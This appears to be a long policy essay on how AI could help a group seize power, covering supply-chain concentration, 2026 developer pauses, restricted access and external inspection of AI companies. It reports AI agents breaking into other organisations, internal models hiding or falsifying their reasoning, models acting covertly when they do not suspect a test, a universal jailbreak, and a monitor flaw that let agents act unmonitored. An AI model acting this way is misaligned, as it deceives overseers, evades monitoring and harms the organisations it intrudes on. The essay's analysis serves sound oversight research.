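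Slow seizures of power give people no such moment. Hungary's governing party won two-thirds of the seats in parliament in 2010, then passed a new constitution and enlarged the constitutional court. Each step was lawful, or arguably so, and no soldier had to choose a side. Poland's Law and Justice party also weakened the courts after 2015, but it lacked the seats to change the constitution and lost power after the 2023 election. A leader could take over an AI programme in the same gradual way, by changing who may use the newest model or which instructions it must follow. Opponents would find it hard to decide which change should make them act.

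### A company with an army

The East India Company is the best-known example of a firm that gained the powers of a state. England's queen gave it a monopoly on trade with Asia in 1600. It hired soldiers to protect its trading posts, and in 1757 it defeated the ruler of Bengal at the Battle of Plassey. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring provinces. The taxes paid for more soldiers, who conquered more land to tax. By the early nineteenth century the Company had about 200,000 soldiers.

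The British state was slow to take control from the East India Company. In 1772 the Company nearly went bankrupt and asked for a government loan, and a year later Parliament used the opportunity to pass its first major law regulating the Company's rule in India. A 1784 law set up a board of ministers to supervise the Company. Parliament ended most of its trade monopoly when its charter came up for renewal in 1813, and its remaining commercial business at the 1833 renewal. The Company still governed India until 1858, when the Crown took over after a huge rebellion that began among the Company's own Indian soldiers.

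Parliament could do all this because the Company depended on it. The Company needed a charter, occasional loans and the Royal Navy, and its directors lived in London, within reach of British courts. Its army was months away by sea, so it posed no threat to Parliament. Many members of Parliament owned shares in the Company, which helps explain the delay. A present-day AI company also depends on its government, such as for permission to build power stations and data centres. But its most powerful models would be in the same country as the government meant to regulate it, and could be used against that government.

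When Britain took over from the East India Company, people in India went from one ruler they could not remove to another. Britain gave them no say, and they did not win independence until 1947. Similarly, nationalising an AI company that had grown too powerful would end the company's bid for power, but the government might then hold just as much power itself.

The 1857 rebellion also shows how much the Company relied on human soldiers. The Company had three separate armies, and most of the rebels came from one, the Bengal Army. The other two stayed largely loyal, which helped the British win. Dividing the forces protected the Company from its own soldiers, but it also helped preserve foreign rule.

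### Rival armies and rival AI companies

Coups have become concentrated in countries very unlike those that lead in AI. Only 12 of the 457 attempts up to 2010 were in Europe, and Powell told VOA that coups were increasingly limited to the world's poorest countries. De Bruin said in Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic* that she had never expected anyone to think her book relevant to the United States, a question raised by President Trump's refusal to accept his defeat in the 2020 election. Applying a 50% success rate to a plot in Washington or Beijing would be a mistake. The reasons people join or resist a coup are more likely to apply there than the numbers are.

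Those reasons would change if AI could replace the human supporters a usurper needs. Plotters would have to approach fewer people, so they would be more likely to stay hidden. AI systems might also be indifferent to ending up on the losing side, which would make *L* zero in the calculation above. A system with any loyalty at all would then never switch sides, however likely the other side was to win. This would help protect against coups if the system were loyal to the law, since it would not join a coup just because the coup was succeeding. If it were secretly loyal to the plotters, a court ruling or a presidential broadcast would make no difference, because the outcome would have been decided earlier, when somebody trained the system.

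A rival AI company is also a poor substitute for a rival army. It has no troops, though it could expose a plot, refuse to supply the plotters or help those resisting them. Its incentives are less clear than those of a presidential guard, which expects a usurper to disband it. A usurper might offer the company a large contract instead. De Bruin's case studies suggest that the most important factor is whether somebody has a strong reason to resist, so asking what each company would lose from a coup would be more useful than counting the companies.

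The comparison with counterbalancing is closer for an army that buys AI-controlled weapons from several suppliers and puts them under separate commands. No single supplier or commander could then take over all the weapons. But the drawbacks might also carry over. If a coup failed to win over every command, the machines could fight each other, perhaps too fast for anyone to negotiate a ceasefire. And officers who expected the new force to replace them might attempt a coup while they still had soldiers to command.

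## Concentration, rivalry and secrecy among AI developers today

The number of AI companies shows how many could try to resist anyone who tried to seize control, though not which of them would. By that measure, the industry looks competitive in 2026. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures concentration at most steps of the supply chain with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which competition authorities use when they review mergers. The index is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. American authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800.

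### Many developers, few suppliers

Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same score, which is easier to picture.

| Step in the supply chain | Largest share | Index | Equal-sized suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models | 19% (one company) | 1,149 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (three companies together) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip design software | 74% (three companies together) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
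| High-bandwidth memory | 57% (one company) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 | 1.0 |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 | 1.0 |

High-bandwidth memory feeds data to an AI chip, packaging joins the two, and the lithography machines print the smallest circuits. The gallium row is by country, and the other rows are by firm.

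AI developers compete for customers but rely on the same few suppliers. One firm sells about 86% of AI chips, and factories in Taiwan make 92% of the most advanced logic chips. A war over Taiwan would hurt all the American developers at once, even if there were many more of them.

A chipmaker could also use its position as a bottleneck to pick the winner, by supplying one developer and turning away the rest, or a government could tell it to. But bottlenecks restrain governments too, since ASML is Dutch, TSMC is Taiwanese, and neither the United States nor China controls the whole supply chain. That restraint works slowly, because chips already in a data centre keep running after deliveries stop. A cutoff might keep a group from reaching the frontier but would do little against one that was already there.

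China has shown that it will use its own bottleneck. It began to require export licences for gallium in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024. Akimitsu argues that the danger is losing the metal altogether, because a higher price would barely matter. If gallium made up 0.1% of the cost of a chip (an invented figure), a tenfold price rise would add only 0.9% to that cost. Without gallium, the manufacturer could not make the chip. China's position in such markets comes from its refining capacity rather than its reserves. For example, China has 1.3% of the world's cobalt reserves but refines 79% of the cobalt. Other countries could build refineries, but that would take years, and the arguments about a decisive lead in AI concern a period of months.

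The figure for AI models is the least reliable. It comes from OpenRouter, a platform that passes requests on to many companies' models, so it leaves out most ordinary users. It also covers only publicly available models. Suppose the company with 19% of the traffic withdrew its models from sale and kept them for its own research. If its customers moved to the other companies in proportion to those companies' shares, the index would rise only from 1,149 to about 1,200. The market would look almost as competitive as before, even though one company might now have a model that nobody else could use.

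A second measure has a similar weakness. Akimitsu cites data from the research organisation Epoch AI on who releases frontier models, which give a concentration index of about 490 for 2025, the same as if about twenty developers had equal shares. But the sample contains 164 models from that year, and a developer well behind the leader can add as many models to the count as the leader does.

Grouping the same releases by country gives a very different result. The index rises from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026. The 2026 figure covers only 23 models up to July, so it could easily change, but the index had already risen by 2025. Chinese organisations released 79 of that year's 164 models and American ones released 68. Those two shares alone put the index above 4,000, equivalent to about two and a half countries with equal shares.

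In July 2026, Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, handled about 66% of OpenRouter's traffic. Open models are useful protection because their makers cannot take them back. If every leading company stopped serving the public, people with enough computers could keep using their copies. How much this would help depends on how far those copies lag behind the best models that companies keep to themselves.

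### Pausing with rivals close behind

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the risks of new models, and dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

This is the clearest case so far of a developer changing a written safety commitment because of its rivals. It is close to the rule Armstrong and colleagues derived for a race, that the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows.

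The change has some merit. If a careful company stops alone, less careful ones take its customers and set the pace of development. A promise that nobody expects a company to keep under pressure isn't worth much, and a weaker policy that several companies follow may be easier for legislators to turn into law. But the commitment now lapses when a rival is close, which is when a company is most tempted to cut corners.

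In September, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. It says that it did this at a "real competitive cost" and that it often makes such decisions without knowing whether other developers have comparable standards, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*.

On 28 September OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, fifty days later, on 17 November.

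Anthropic followed on 30 November. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that the company put off training its next model by at least six weeks, and that chief executive Dario Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for AI research. On 19 November, Anthropic had raised $81 billion in the largest stock market flotation on record, so it has shareholders who may object to what Amodei called "costly delays".

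These decisions are easier to explain if companies weigh the risk of falling behind against the risk of a disaster, as states do in the model by Roussel and colleagues, than if they do whatever it takes to get ahead. OpenAI's complaint that it doesn't know its competitors' standards also fits the model, in which trust determines the outcome over a wide range of costs.

The pauses were short, though. A company that believes it is several months ahead can give up six or seven weeks without losing its lead. Anthropic's delay could be consistent with its February policy, if it thought it had a significant lead. A pause by a company that was clearly behind would be a better test. Outsiders also get a biased picture, because companies announce their pauses but have no reason to announce that they are hurrying.

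By waiting 14 days, Anthropic gives up two weeks of whatever the new model would have added to research at today's pace. If automated research made progress ten times as fast, the same wait could sacrifice up to twenty weeks of progress at today's pace. Developers would then lose the most progress by waiting voluntarily when people most needed the time to check the new model.

### Asking for rules that bind everyone

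Both companies want legislation to help. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) says commercial incentives cause a "race to the bottom" that makes the dangers of AI worse. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation in five parts, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over the work of improving itself. As Ortutay describes it, the law would block companies from training or deploying models beyond certain capability levels unless safety and security had improved to match.

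OpenAI has proposed limiting how much more capable superintelligence can become than people, with shared standards so that cautious companies don't lose out. If such a limit applied to everyone, it would also cap the advantage of whoever controlled the best AI. Few other safety proposals directly address the risk that one group seizes control.

Dziuda's account of the race to AGI suggests that companies may sincerely want rules like these. A less flattering explanation is that strict rules favor companies that can afford to follow them. When Amodei made an earlier set of proposals in June, Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance (*Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). Which explanation fits better depends on the details of the rules. A testing requirement that costs every developer the same amount is hardest on the smallest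 and could drive some of them out, whereas a limit that applies only to the most advanced models holds back the leader and lets others catch up.

Amodei argues that Anthropic's example improves the industry because competitors copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. He admits that this works best when Anthropic is in the lead, and that its being in the lead speeds everyone up. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is therefore encouraging both a race towards better safety practices and a race towards superintelligence. If the leading developers' safety practices are still inadequate, the improvement in safety does not justify the faster race to superintelligence.

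OpenAI also plans to publish its progress in "perplexity", a measure of how well a model predicts text, which it regards as its closest approximation to a model's IQ. This would help the public and regulators follow its progress. It would also show competitors how close they are to OpenAI. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, that knowledge can make a race safer or more dangerous. The benefit to overseers seems more certain than the harm, since developers can already learn a lot about each other by testing released products.

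### Models that never leave the building

Outsiders can compare only the models that companies sell. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said that both have unreleased models far more powerful than any they have released, and that employees are discussing whether to keep future frontier models internal permanently.

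All of these people are anonymous, and "far more powerful" is not a measurement, but there is some public evidence for the gap. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years. Exame reports that the communities around Lean and Mathlib, tools for checking proofs by computer, said they had verified the result. This is good evidence of a gap in mathematics, but much weaker evidence of one in hacking, persuasion or military planning, the abilities a usurper would want.

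The employees who oppose releasing the models are worried about safety, and they may well be right. Mills's sources said the models are difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. But if the companies kept the models internal, at most a few thousand people could use the best AI in the world directly, and some of them could use it much more freely than others. The public, which used to get a restricted version some months later, might never get one.

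Some people would have AI companies keep their models to themselves and offer outsiders only products built with them, for business, science and mathematics. This would share the gains, but customers who see only the finished product are less likely to discover a secret loyalty in the model than customers who can question it directly.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Amodei's legislative proposals therefore include risk assessments for models that companies use only internally. Laws that apply when a model is released would not cover these models.

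According to the same sources, developers used to rely on a model's written reasoning to see what it was doing, but the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or given a false account of it. This would also make a secret loyalty harder for a developer's own staff to notice.

### How incidents become public

Full details of the break-in at Hugging Face became public in about a week. Hugging Face detected the intrusion first, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own AI was responsible. Google took much longer to disclose that its Gemini AI had hacked into three companies in May during a test of its cybersecurity abilities. It did so on 18 September, after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*. KTVU lists both cases, along with Anthropic's announcement on 30 July that Claude had broken into three organisations. Anthropic's staff found those break-ins by reviewing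 141,000 test runs.

A four-month delay may mean that a company kept quiet, or that it hadn't noticed for much of that time. The second possibility is no more reassuring, because a developer that can overlook a break-in at another company could also overlook an executive secretly using its computers for a private project.

Outside observers can see an attack and still not know who was behind it. In September, AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website. The research lab Transluce found tactics consistent with those of OpenAI's agents but would not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI.

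All of these cases involved systems that belonged to somebody else, so an outsider had the chance to notice. Somebody who used an internal model to plan a seizure of power, or to build a loyalty into the next model, would not be noticed by another company in this way. The 2026 disclosures are therefore evidence about accidents that affect outsiders. They don't show that a plot inside a developer would come out within a week, or even within four months.

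### Approved customers only

Companies and the US government have most tightly restricted access to AI models that are good at hacking. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic warned that its Mythos model could find software flaws that criminals might exploit. In early June President Trump signed an executive order that allowed federal officials to vet the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order described participation as voluntary.

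*OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department effectively banned Anthropic's Mythos 5 within days of its launch. A directive blocked foreign nationals from using it or its sister model, Fable 5, and Anthropic complied by taking both offline. Two weeks later, on 26 June, the government let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks or run infrastructure.

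On the same day, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved. It called this temporary and said such a process should not become the long-term default. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) described the arrangement as a shift of power from the technology companies to the government.

OpenAI said in September that only a small group of testers would get the full hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra, while the version on general sale refuses advanced hacking requests.

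Giving defenders a head start makes sense because a model that finds flaws in software helps attackers until somebody repairs them. Forethought recommended this order of access for hacking tools in its report on coups. It also recommended against leaving a dangerous capability with a single actor, and the June arrangement followed that advice less well. One administration decided who could buy from two competing companies. A customer it rejected could not simply go to the other company, so competition between them no longer offered much protection against favouritism.

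A list of approved customers also does not restrain the company that owns the model. Its executives can still use the unrestricted version unless rules cover them too.

At least some of the limits did not last. OpenAI expected to make Sol more widely available within weeks, and Scripps News notes that Anthropic has kept releasing updates to Mythos and Fable. Even temporary limits set a precedent, because companies and officials now know that officials can take a leading model off the market within days.

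It may also have given companies a reason to be less candid. David Sacks, an investor who co-leads Trump's council of technology advisers, complained that Amodei had come to Washington and announced that he had built a cyber weapon. Some of Trump's allies blame Anthropic for the need for closer scrutiny. A developer that warns officials about its own model may lose weeks of sales that it might have kept by saying nothing. There is no sign yet that a company has kept quiet for this reason, but a government that wants early warnings should avoid punishing the first company to give one.

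OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their rules again in November. OpenAI began screening outside services that give users direct access to its models, and Anthropic clarified which people and businesses its regional restrictions cover, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026). Tighter screening could make distillation harder, which would protect the developers' work but also help the leader stay ahead.

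### Developers and their governments

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. The force is meant to coordinate federal policy and keep the United States ahead in AI, which Trump prefers to call "super intelligence". Clayton told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high", according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). Days earlier he had rejected a pause on more advanced models and called superintelligence a national security issue, Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports.

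The Force's first job is to write a report within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI, which should be ready around the beginning of February 2027. It will also review how companies report breaches and other incidents, which could shorten the delays seen in 2026. The Force does not build AI, and its task does not require companies to merge, so it is very different from a new Manhattan Project.

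Its membership gives more cause for concern. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* names the other leaders as the Pentagon's chief technology officer, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the head of the federal personnel office. All are presidential appointees, and the Force reports to the president and his chief of staff, so it would be poorly placed to stop a president who wanted to use AI to stay in power. The FTC also enforces competition law, so its chairman could have to choose between restraining a dominant American developer and preserving America's lead.

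Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also advises the president on AI. Nvidia makes the chips that most AI developers depend on, so he has an interest in who is allowed to buy them. Akimitsu cites the economist Luigi Zingales's argument that market power gives a firm the means and the motive to seek political power, which it can then use to protect its market. One would expect a firm doing this to start with a role like Huang's, though his role does not prove that Nvidia is doing it.

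Governments also have leverage over developers through access to electricity. Connecting a new power station to the grid in the United States now typically takes about five years, up from less than two in 2008. Officials who can shorten the wait for one company can help it outgrow its rivals without giving it public money.

American developers and their government still disagree in public. The administration wants to be first and has resisted tighter regulation. Two months after Clayton rejected a pause, Anthropic delayed its next model and asked Congress to slow the whole industry. A national project under the president's command could hardly have done that. But Amodei also says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He and Clayton accept this reason for racing and disagree about how much caution it allows.

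OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published with the company on 30 November, says that competition helps prevent a concentration of power and that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. In an earlier post, Altman warned that AI could concentrate power in a single person or company. A single government could do the same harm, and it is odd to leave governments out after the events of June.

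Less is publicly known about how Chinese developers deal with their own state. They often publish their model weights, which anyone can then copy, and this is hard to reconcile with a plan to win by hoarding the best AI. But a Chinese company could withhold a better model, as American companies do. China's export ban on gallium shows that its government will use control of a scarce input to put political pressure on foreign rivals, but it does not show what the Communist Party would do with a superintelligence at home.

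The US and Chinese governments have opened some contact. Amodei welcomes the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but Trump said on 29 September that he did not want to work with Xi Jinping on governing AI. A hotline could keep either government from mistaking an accident for an attack, though neither would learn from it what the other's best model can do.

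### Access without evidence of intent

The most troubling change in 2026 for anyone worried about one group seizing control is the talk of developers permanently keeping their best models to themselves, because a group with exclusive access could start planning immediately. The White House's control over customers is also troubling because it can make several competing companies behave like one. The country figures give some reason to worry about two states dominating everyone else, but they count the models each country releases and don't measure how powerful those models are.

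Other signs are more encouraging. Customers have many developers to choose from, many good models are free to download, and companies have slowed down in defiance of both their competitors and the government. A company trying to seize control would be unlikely to give its rivals seven weeks to catch up, although it could keep using its existing models in the meantime. The bottlenecks in chip supply are harder to classify because they could help or hinder a usurper, depending on who controls them.

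None of these indicators measures intent. A chief executive who held back a model for fear that it might escape would follow the same release schedule as one who wanted it for private use. Good intentions are also only limited reassurance, because a company's leaders and owners can change while its exclusive access remains. It would be more useful to know how many employees can use the newest model, who can switch off the logs of its use, and how much computing power goes to projects that most of the staff cannot see. A developer could determine all three today, and a faction preparing to seize control would probably have to change at least one of them first.

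## External inspection of AI developers

Outsiders can learn who uses a developer's newest model, and for what, only if someone gives them access. In September 2026, after AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems, several companies promised to give outsiders this access. Inspectors have so far mostly looked for AI that might escape its developers' control, and have done little to look for people who might misuse AI that obeys them.

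### What an inspector would need to see

Preparing to seize control with AI takes computing power, so an inspector would want a record of every job run on a developer's chips and who requested it. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and its records account for 92,000. The other 8,000 could be idle or broken, but if only 3,000 usually are, the developer should explain the remaining 5,000.

The inspector would also have to test the company's best model, whether or not the company plans to sell it. Staff normally use a model for some weeks before customers do, but it would be much more worrying if a dozen people had spent a year using a model far better than the one customers had.

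A model's behaviour depends partly on whose instructions take priority, which somebody at the company decides. An inspector would need to know who can change the order of priority, whether the chief executive can overrule a refusal, and who can use copies of the model that lack the usual restrictions. The inspector could check logs of senior staff's requests to see whether they had used such copies, provided those staff cannot edit the logs. To rule out tampering during training, the inspector would also need records of the training data, each change to the model and who approved it.

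Outside evaluations cover little of this.

| What an inspector would need to check | What outside evaluators usually examine |
|---|---|
| Computing use | Little beyond what a particular test requires |
| Internal models | Models close to release, and more recently some internal ones |
| Who may give which instructions | How the model responds to instructions, but not who can change its rules |
| Senior staff's use of models | Not part of the usual tests |
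| Training integrity | Selected data and training records, in a few recent agreements |

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists the information that companies could give evaluators. The list includes rules on employees' access to models only at the fullest of its three levels of disclosure.

### Testing models before release

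Charnock and colleagues also describe three levels of access to the model. At the lowest, AL1, evaluators have "black-box" access, so they can question the model and read its answers and sometimes its written reasoning. AL2 adds "grey-box" access to some internal signals, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word, and lets evaluators train the model further on their own data. At AL3, evaluators have "white-box" access, so they can study and alter the model's internal workings, and they get detailed information about how the company built and tested it. The model can stay on the developer's computers at all three levels.

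In January 2026, outside evaluators often had little time and only black-box access. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less, which is enough to find obvious problems but rarely enough to design new tests.

Companies also control what evaluators may publish. The contract terms in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) require evaluators to get the company's written approval before publishing and treat everything an unreleased model produces as confidential. OpenAI offers to pay its evaluators and says payment never depends on the results. But under these terms, an evaluator who found that an unreleased model was unusually obedient to one executive could not tell the public without OpenAI's permission.

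External inspectors can also lack the power to delay a model's release while they check a repair, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the safeguards meant to stop people using the model for serious hacking. Its experts needed six hours to find a "universal jailbreak", a method that gets round the safeguards in general rather than for a single request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed this. But according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), AISI could not properly test the final version before OpenAI released it.

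Even a thorough test may not predict how a model will behave outside the test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control, makes this point in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). This limitation matters even more for a hidden loyalty, which might affect the model's behavior only in a situation the testers never thought to create.

### Hiding the questions and the model

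Evaluators who test a model through its developer's own service have to reveal their questions, and the developer could then train the model to pass. Developers rarely hand over the model itself instead, because somebody might steal it. In August 2026, Google and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Miles Brundage runs, tried to avoid both problems with a "double-blind" evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

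MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* describes how AVERI tested a Google model. Google sent its model and AVERI sent its questions, both encrypted, to an enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer whose memory the computer's owner cannot read. Both sides first had to approve the program that would run there, and the hardware produced evidence that it was running only that program. Where one side wanted to keep part of its code secret, software checked that the hidden part could call only approved functions, none of which could send data out. This kept the questions hidden from Google and kept the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, hidden from AVERI. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. It gave Google a confidential report, and neither published a safety score.

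AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent. The program included some Google code that AVERI could not inspect and the software could not restrict. Google's services also signed and checked the evidence from the hardware, and outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm that it matched the published design. The model fit on one chip, whereas the most capable models need many. Encryption slowed the computing by less than 5%, and most of the effort went into legal agreements and reviewing code.

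This approach eases the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman found in arms control, because the evaluator learns something about the model's safety without learning how to copy it. But it tests only the model that the developer loads into the enclave. A company could submit an uncorrupted model and keep a more capable or a corrupted one for its executives.

### Looking inside the model and its training

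Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions in 13.2% of cases. The rate rose to 24.2% when researchers deleted the parts of its reasoning in which it suspected a test. Models do not always state this suspicion. When Anthropic examined the internal workings of its Mythos Preview model, it found signs of this awareness in 6.5% of cases, but the model mentioned it in only 0.8%.

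Apollo, which specialises in testing for deception, wants outside evaluators to have the same access as a company's own evaluators. They could read the model's unedited reasoning, study its internal activity, and use any tool the company has for making a model treat a test as real. Apollo is concerned about AI that pursues its own aims, but a model with a secret loyalty could also behave well whenever it recognised a test.

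In July, Apollo also proposed that outsiders inspect the training process, because a problem might appear halfway through training and be hidden by the end. MINT Research describes three levels of access. Evaluators would first test versions of the model saved during training. They would then see the training data and the tasks and rewards used to shape its behaviour. At the deepest level, they would review the developer's conduct, including every change it made during training, what prompted each one and how it dealt with warning signs. An inspector who also asked who had ordered each change would be well placed to notice someone building a loyalty into the model.

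After the Hugging Face break-in, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI and used about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct what its agents had done. Evaluators have rarely had this much access, but the investigation's agreed scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training.

In a separate trial from 21 July to 11 August, the non-profits METR and Redwood each sent a researcher into OpenAI to examine the system that monitors its agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some of the technical staff. They found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive details from the summary, and the evaluators were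 not free to disclose the cuts. OpenAI says it has repaired the flaws affecting the safeguards it was using, but, as with GPT-5.5, the people who found the flaws had not verified the repairs.

The trial shows that outside inspectors can find important problems once they have internal access. The inspectors also examined a system that monitors AI agents, and a similar inspection could check whether executives are monitored.

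### From pledges to contracts

In his September essay, Amodei proposed embedded evaluators as the first of three steps for slowing AI development. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that independent organisations would have continuing access, much like an employee's, to a company's systems, training processes and safety practices. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also embed evaluators.

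On 29 September executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House. They agreed to monitor what their AI can do and whether it follows human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) notes that nobody had settled who would pay the evaluators, how much they could see or whom they would report to.

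Anthropic has gone furthest in carrying out its pledge. By December it had given six METR researchers company laptops, office space and about the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment teams. It also encourages employees to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR can publish its conclusions without permission. Anthropic may ask it to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and model design details, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Anthropic also has two lower tiers for evaluators, and those in the lowest still need its permission to publish.

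Of these arrangements, this one comes closest to what would be needed to detect a planned seizure of power, because METR can examine the company's practices as well as its models. Its main limitation is that METR sees roughly what the risk teams see, so executives who hid a project from those teams would probably hide it from METR too.

METR had already published a report in November, based on its earlier work at Anthropic. It found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before. METR had seen benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviewed researchers. Anthropic removed a lot from the published version. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that this made the findings harder to check but said that the details could show others how to go faster. He may be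 right, but if the removed material included which projects used the most computing power, the public would also need it to judge who might be getting far ahead.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. A team of six from Apollo will spend four months looking for models that secretly work against their developers. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. Transluce has six weeks to assess the company's own safety tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training.

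These are serious investigations by capable people, but they fall short of what Altman promised. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, notes that the evaluators cannot read the company's internal messages, may speak only to certain staff, and have not been asked to check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can, however, say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. The best witnesses to an attempt to seize control would be the colleagues of the person attempting it, so the restriction on publishing what employees say could matter more than any limit on testing the model.

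Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from suppliers of general-purpose models and request access to source code. It can also evaluate the models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. These powers date only from August 2026, so there is little record to judge them by. The Act applies mainly to models that companies put on the European market, so it may not cover models that developers use only internally. It also exempts AI used only for military or national security purposes.

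Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that will require yearly independent audits of companies that develop the most advanced models and have annual revenue above $500 million. The requirement takes effect at the start of 2028, and the companies must publish summaries of the results. A compliance audit can find only breaches of existing rules, so if a company has no rule about what its chief executive may do with an internal model, the auditor will have no breach to report on that subject.

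| Arrangement | Who chooses the inspectors | Can a developer refuse? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pledge | Anthropic | Yes | Six METR researchers have access |
| OpenAI's pledge | OpenAI | Yes | Four limited agreements signed |
| White House accord | Each company | Yes | Signed, with access and funding left open |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Only by risking a fine | Enforceable since August |
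| Illinois law | The developer, which must hire an independent auditor | No, if the law covers it | Audits begin in 2028 |

AI companies can withdraw the deepest access they give to outside inspectors, while the laws they must obey either take effect later or don't cover some of the models that matter most.

### Checking what the computers are doing

On 10 November the AI Futures Project proposed that developers disclose how they divide their computing power, and that these disclosures be verified. It called this "a promising first step toward pacing the frontier". Eight days later it proposed slowing AI development by moving computing power from some uses to others.

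*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) suggested something similar in August. Under this proposal, if automated research became too dangerous, companies would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest work towards making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. Checking whether a company had complied would require a reliable account of what its computers were doing.

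Parts of external inspection are already feasible. The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) says inspectors could verify the amount and allocation of computing power now or in the near future. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes a simple check in which an auditor sends puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run, but the auditor learns nothing about the work itself.

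*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes a more demanding check, in which devices would record the data passing between a developer's computers and inspectors would repeat some of the declared calculations to see whether the results matched. The developer and the inspectors would each supply computers they trusted to repeat the calculations, then compare the answers.

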